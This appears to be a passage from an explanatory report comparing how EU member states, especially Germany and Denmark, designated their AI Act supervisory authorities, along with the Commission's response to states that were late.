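Most member states seemed to have missed the deadline, according to a Commission official cited in Kroet's Euronews article, although the article began by calling Germany one of "several" late states. Some governments had sent notifications, which the Commission was still considering. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, which recorded the position on 23 July 2025, also found most states behind schedule, and some of them had only announcements or drafts.

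The most detailed later evidence is a tracker by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI safety. On 17 June 2026, it listed nine states that had designated both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority: Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta and Slovenia. Another 12, including Germany, had a draft law, an announcement or only one of the two authorities. Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece had designated neither.

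Three of the nine were certainly late. Italy's law took effect in October 2025, Slovenia's in November and Finland's in January 2026. The other six could have been on time. This fits a count by the law blog Technology's Legal Edge (2025), which placed Ireland among the first six in mid-September. Denmark's law took effect on the day of the deadline, but the tracker gives no dates for the other five, so fewer than six may have been on time.

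The tracker isn't fully reliable. Its entry for Germany still listed the KI-MIG as awaiting a Bundestag vote six days after the Bundestag had passed it. It also lists Italy as the first state with a national law on the AI Act, although Denmark's was in force two months earlier. Adding Germany brings the total to ten, but other states may have followed by late 2026. The lower house of Poland's parliament passed a law on 11 June 2026, the same day as the Bundestag, and only the upper house still had to approve it.

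### Why the counts differ

The European Commission's official list of contact points, in *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, had eight names in April 2026. Marcelin (2026) found the same number in March in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a briefing for the European Parliament's research service. Euronews (2025) found seven in mid-September 2025, so the list grew by only one name in about six months, while Italy, Slovenia and Finland brought laws into force.

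Only five of the eight states on the list are among the tracker's nine. Denmark, Finland, Hungary and Malta had designated their authorities but were missing from the list. Latvia, Luxembourg and Spain were on the list, although the tracker considered their work unfinished. In 2023, before the AI Act became law, Spain set up a special agency to supervise AI, but in June 2026 the law that was to name its notifying authority was still a draft.

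Other counts differ because they mix designations with plans. The law firm Clyde & Co's guide *Preparing for enforcement* (May 2025) lists authorities in a single "Designated/Expected" column. By that standard, Germany had an authority from December 2024, when the KIMÜG first named the Bundesnetzagentur. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, lists official designations separately from authorities that appear only in drafts or announcements.

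According to the law firm CMS's *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, all member states "complied" and notified about 2,000 authorities between them. This can't be right as a count of AI Act designations, since Germany had made none by the deadline and the Commission's own list was mostly blank eight months later. The figure probably includes the many authorities that already check toys, machinery and other goods under older EU laws. Some of them will supervise AI in those products, but their existence doesn't show that a state had carried out its duty under Article 70.

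### Five countries compared

The table compares Germany with two states that acted earlier and two that still had only drafts in mid-June 2026, six weeks before the KI-MIG took effect. The Netherlands did not publish its draft until April, so it almost certainly acted later than Germany.

| Country | Date of designation | Legal instrument | Lead authority | Data protection authorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
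| Denmark | 2 August 2025, for the bans only | Act no. 467 of 14 May 2025 | Agency for Digital Government | Supervise two of the bans |
| Italy | 10 October 2025 | Law no. 132/2025 | National Cybersecurity Agency | Not named as market surveillance authority |
| Germany | 29 July 2026 | KI-MIG | Bundesnetzagentur | Not chosen for federal police and courts; the Länder can choose them for their own public bodies |
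| France | None by mid-June 2026 | Draft law | Directorate-General for Competition, Consumer Affairs and Fraud Control (proposed) | Not the proposed coordinator |
| Netherlands | None by mid-June 2026 | Draft law of April 2026 | Data Protection Authority and State Inspectorate for Digital Infrastructure (proposed) | Joint coordinator (proposed) |

Some of the states that named their authorities early had an easier route than Germany, which needed a statute. Ireland used a statutory instrument and Hungary a government decree, so neither had to take a bill through parliament. Denmark also passed a statute, but it was much narrower than Germany's.

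### What Denmark had and had not done

Reports in 2025 described Denmark as the first member state to finish. A year later, the Danish newspaper B.T. ran a report from the news agency Ritzau with a summary saying that Denmark had not yet designated its national supervisors. The two accounts can both be true because Denmark had planned two laws and passed only one.

The minister for digital affairs, Caroline Stage Olsen, introduced the first bill in February 2025. Olsen (2025), in *Skriftlig fremsættelse*, her written statement to parliament, described its purpose as a framework for supervising banned AI systems and planned a second law for high-risk systems. The result was Folketinget's *Lov om supplerende bestemmelser til forordningen om kunstig intelligens* (2025), an act of the Danish parliament with only 13 sections. It made the Agency for Digital Government (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen)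 the notifying authority and single point of contact, and divided supervision of the bans among three bodies:

- The Agency for Digital Government supervises the bans on manipulation, exploiting vulnerable people, social scoring, the untargeted collection of facial images, and inferring emotions at work or in education.
- The data protection authority supervises the bans on predicting crimes from a person's profile alone and on using biometric data to infer traits such as religion.
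- The Court Administration supervises the courts' own use of AI, except when they act as courts.

Denmark's act leaves out the ban on live facial recognition by the police, probably because the country has an opt-out from much of EU law on policing. From the first day, the act allowed the authorities to demand information, enter business premises without a court order, examine an AI system on the spot and order a company to stop a banned practice. Breaches are punishable by fines. German authorities got comparable powers almost a year later.

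The agency did not announce that it had completed its first checks on banned practices until September 2026 (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet*, 2026). The checks apparently included telemarketing companies, which are similar to the call centres that vzbv had worried about in Germany. Even an authority designated on time therefore took more than a year to finish its first checks, so Germany may have lost fewer investigations than one would expect from the 361-day delay.

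The second Danish law was meant to cover the rest of the AI Act. Digitaliseringsstyrelsen sent out a draft for comment in September 2025 with *Høring over udkast til forslag til lov om supplerende bestemmelser* (2025). The draft would have replaced the first law and added rules for supervising high-risk systems and transparency from 2 August 2026. Folketinget's legislative programme scheduled the bill for late February 2026. The government introduced it, but Denmark held an election in March and the bill lapsed.

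The transparency rules then took effect on 2 August 2026 without a Danish supervisor, as B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported four days later. Johan Busse, who chairs Denmark's Data Ethics Council, said that people who discover an unlabelled deepfake have no real way to complain. The ministry expected to reintroduce the bill in the next parliamentary year, but Andreas Holbak Espersen of the business association Dansk Industri objected that companies can't postpone their own compliance until then.

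B.T.'s summary was too broad, since Denmark did have supervisors for the bans. But by August 2026, Denmark was behind Germany on transparency. Someone in Munich who came across an unlabelled deepfake that month could complain to the Bundesnetzagentur. The gap for high-risk systems matters less for now, since those rules do not apply yet.

By the August 2025 deadline, Denmark had at least one notifying authority and one market surveillance authority, as Article 70 requires, but its market surveillance authorities had no powers to enforce most of the Act. Whether it fully met the deadline depends on how one reads the article. The missing powers made little practical difference in the first year, when little besides the bans applied.

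Germany could have copied Denmark by passing a short law on the bans first and leaving the harder disputes about policing and the Länder for later. Denmark took 77 days from introducing its bill to signing it, while the KI-MIG took 135 days from reaching the Bundestag to the president's signature. Even the Danish pace would have left Merz's new government only 11 of its 88 days before the deadline to write the bill and get it through cabinet. A short law would have been more realistic for the previous government, if it had started in the summer of 2024.

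### The role of data protection authorities

Hacker, the law professor who thought that the UKIM might breach EU law, also said at the Science Media Center briefing that many member states were putting their data protection authorities in charge of sensitive fields, such as biometrics and law enforcement. He called Germany "rather the exception" in this respect.

Denmark's arrangement partly supports Hacker's claim that Germany is an exception, since the Danish data protection authority supervises the bans closest to policing. Malta has made its data protection commissioner a market surveillance authority, and drafts in Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Slovakia also give data protection authorities a role. But the Future of Life Institute's tracker lists no data protection authority among the market surveillance authorities of Cyprus, Hungary, Italy and Lithuania, four of the nine states that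 had finished naming their authorities by June 2026. The tracker's entries are short and may leave out special arrangements for the police, so they don't disprove Hacker's claim, but they make it doubtful.

In a text published by Folketinget, the Danish parliament, the Danish government also interprets Article 74(8) as Germany does, as letting a state choose another authority on the same conditions. That interpretation doesn't settle whether the UKIM meets those conditions. The German cabinet's later concession to the Länder brought Germany closer to the model Hacker preferred.

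Hacker wrongly said that France was putting everything under its central data protection authority. The French draft extends the tasks of many existing authorities to AI, with the Directorate-General for Competition, Consumer Affairs and Fraud Control as coordinator and single point of contact. He may have been thinking of the French data protection authority's request for the role, which Clyde & Co recorded in May 2025. Luxembourg is closer to what he described, because its draft makes the data protection authority the main market surveillance authority.

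The models vary widely, as Hacker said. Cyprus gave all three roles to its Commissioner of Communications, while Ireland divided market surveillance among 15 existing bodies and planned a new National AI Office to coordinate them. The Dutch draft involves ten authorities. The German law is fairly centralised by comparison for private companies, but it may be one of the most fragmented in the EU for public bodies.

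### What the Commission did about late states

Before the deadline, the Commission wrote to governments stressing that they needed to set up their authorities in time. On its web page, it warned that it "may launch a formal infringement procedure" against any state without a market surveillance authority. No AI Act case against Germany or any other state was found among the infringement decisions reported between August 2025 and November 2026. A letter opening a case against a single government could have gone unreported, since press reports usually focus on the main cases, but letters to most EU governments would probably have been reported.

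The large number of late states doesn't explain this restraint, since the Commission sent letters to 18 countries in September 2026 over parts of the EU's electricity market rules alone, according to The Brussels Times' *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms* (2026). Those cases concerned directives, however, for which the Commission routinely checks whether states have reported their national laws on time. The Commission may also have been reluctant to sue over the AI Act's system of supervision while trying to change that system. The Digital Omnibus, which it proposed in November 2025, was meant to move some supervision from the member states to the AI Office, as Marcelin explains.

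An infringement procedure begins with a letter of formal notice, and the government usually has two months to reply. If the Commission is not satisfied, it sends a "reasoned opinion" with a final deadline, and after that it can take the state to the EU's Court of Justice. A first judgment would normally establish the breach without imposing a fine. The Commission can ask for a fine in the first case if a state has not reported its national law implementing a directive, but this does not apply to regulations such as the AI Act. Germany would therefore have faced a fine only if it had lost in court, still failed to designate its authorities and then lost a second case.

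The Court decides whether a state is in breach by looking at the situation when the deadline in the reasoned opinion expires. Germany designated its authorities in July 2026, apparently before the Commission had sent a first letter, so a case over the delay itself would now almost certainly fail. The Commission could still bring a case over the UKIM if it decides that the chamber does not meet the Act's conditions for independence.
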